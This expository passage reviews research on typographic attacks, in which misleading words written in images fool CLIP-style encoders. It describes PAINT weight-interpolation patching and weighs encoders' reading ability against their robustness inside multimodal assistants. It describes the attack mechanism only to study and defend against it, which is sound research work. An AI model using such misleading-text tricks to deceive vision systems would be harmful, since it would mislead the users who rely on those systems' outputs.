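Anyone who already has a CLIP model may not be able to afford a new one. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, changed finished models with a method called PAINT (Patching with Interpolation). They first fine-tuned the model on the task where it did badly. Then they averaged its weights before and after fine-tuning:

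$$\theta_{\text{patch}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zs}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{zs}}$ contains the original zero-shot model's weights, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ contains the fine-tuned weights, and $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1. The calculation is the same for every weight in the network. For example, if a weight was 1.0 before fine-tuning and 1.5 after, $\alpha=0.4$ gives 1.2.

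Ilharco and colleagues average the weights because fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model forget other things. At $\alpha=0$ the model is the original, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the fine-tuned model, with all of the improvement on the new task and all of the forgetting. Networks aren't linear, so a model halfway between two good ones isn't guaranteed to work. But with CLIP, they found values of $\alpha$ that gave most of the improvement on the new task with hardly any loss of accuracy on ImageNet. They chose $\alpha$ by testing the averaged models on held-out pictures from both tasks.

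Stopping the fine-tuning early or using a smaller learning rate gave similar trade-offs, but averaging lets a user try many values of $\alpha$ after a single fine-tuning run. The patched model is no slower than the original.

To make CLIP resist typographic attacks, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on SUN397, a set of photographs from 397 scene categories. A program wrote the name of a random wrong category on each photograph, varying the font, size, colour and position. They kept the text encoder's vectors for the class names fixed during fine-tuning, so the patched model can still compare pictures with any text.

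Fine-tuning took 2,000 steps of 128 pictures each, or 256,000 pictures including repeats. Cao and colleagues' models each processed more than 40,000 times as many.

The test used the 110 photographs with handwritten notes that later papers call PAINT. None of the objects or written words was a SUN397 category. Even so, the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on these photographs rose by 41 percentage points, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. The model therefore learned something general about misleading writing that carried over from printed fonts to handwriting and from scenes to objects.

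The 41-point improvement is about 45 photographs, so it could easily be off by ten points in either direction, but it is too large to be chance. Ilharco and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to mislead before patching and that patching worked better on them.

The test doesn't show whether the model learned to ignore the writing or to read the note and avoid whatever it said. Either strategy would do well, since the model only had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. The fine-tuning might encourage avoidance, because the written category was always wrong. Photographs with correct notes, such as a mug with the word "mug" on it, would distinguish the two. A model that avoids the written word would do worse on them than on photographs with blank notes.

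The small loss on ImageNet also doesn't fully measure the harm from patching, since those pictures rarely require reading. A patched model might keep its ImageNet accuracy and still become worse at finding a poster by its title. Fine-tuning on a mixture of pictures, some where the writing is misleading and others where it is the answer, might help. Ilharco and colleagues patched a ViT-L/14 on nine tasks at once, including handwritten digits and house numbers, and on average it came within half a point of separate models for each task. But that mixture didn't include misleading words.

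Unlike Defense-Prefix, PAINT changes the image vectors, so a search engine would have to process its collection again, but only once.

### Encoders that have to read

Removing text from the training data has become less attractive as more people use image encoders inside assistants, which have to read receipts, charts and screenshots. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders by their average score on eleven tests, three of which cover charts, documents and text in pictures. An encoder that couldn't read would lose points on all three, even if it became better at resisting misleading words.

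The scores only roughly measure the encoder's own reading ability, because they also depend on the language model. The largest version of MetaCLIP 2, a recent CLIP-style encoder from Meta, scored 39.1 on text in pictures with one language model and 31.8 with another, at the same input resolution.

Newer encoders don't always read text better than CLIP. *Înțelegi Românește?* (2026) compared CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 as encoders for Romanian-language assistants. SigLIP 2 generally matched or beat SigLIP, but CLIP did far better than either on documents and other text. The paper suggests, as a plausible explanation and not a result, that CLIP keeps more of the fine detail needed to tell letters apart, while the SigLIP models concentrate on meaning.

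That ranking is roughly the reverse of the one on SCAM, where SigLIP resisted handwritten notes much better than OpenAI's CLIP. This is only weak evidence of a trade-off between reading well and resisting misleading words, because it rests on a single comparison in one language and the encoders differ in their training data, loss function and resolution. Head suppression made some models much harder to mislead while preserving most of their reading ability, which suggests that any trade-off isn't strict.

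Scores on reading tests don't show how robust the newest encoders are, and SigLIP's results on SCAM may not hold for SigLIP 2. Mao and colleagues' figures for SigLIP 2 can't confirm whether those results hold, because the figures don't separate the effect of the words from the effect of covering part of the image.

Better reading doesn't seem to have removed the problem from assistants either. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes current assistants as nearly perfect at reading text in images. But it cites an earlier test in which assistants asked to identify a font tended to report the words instead, much like people in the Stroop test.

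The benefit of a text-free encoder is also uncertain for these assistants, since a more robust encoder didn't help LLaVA in Westerhoff and colleagues' experiment. That encoder could still read, so a text-free one might do better. But the assistant couldn't answer many of the questions people ask about signs, forms and packaging unless a separate text-recognition model supplied the words. The language model would then receive the misleading word again, as text.
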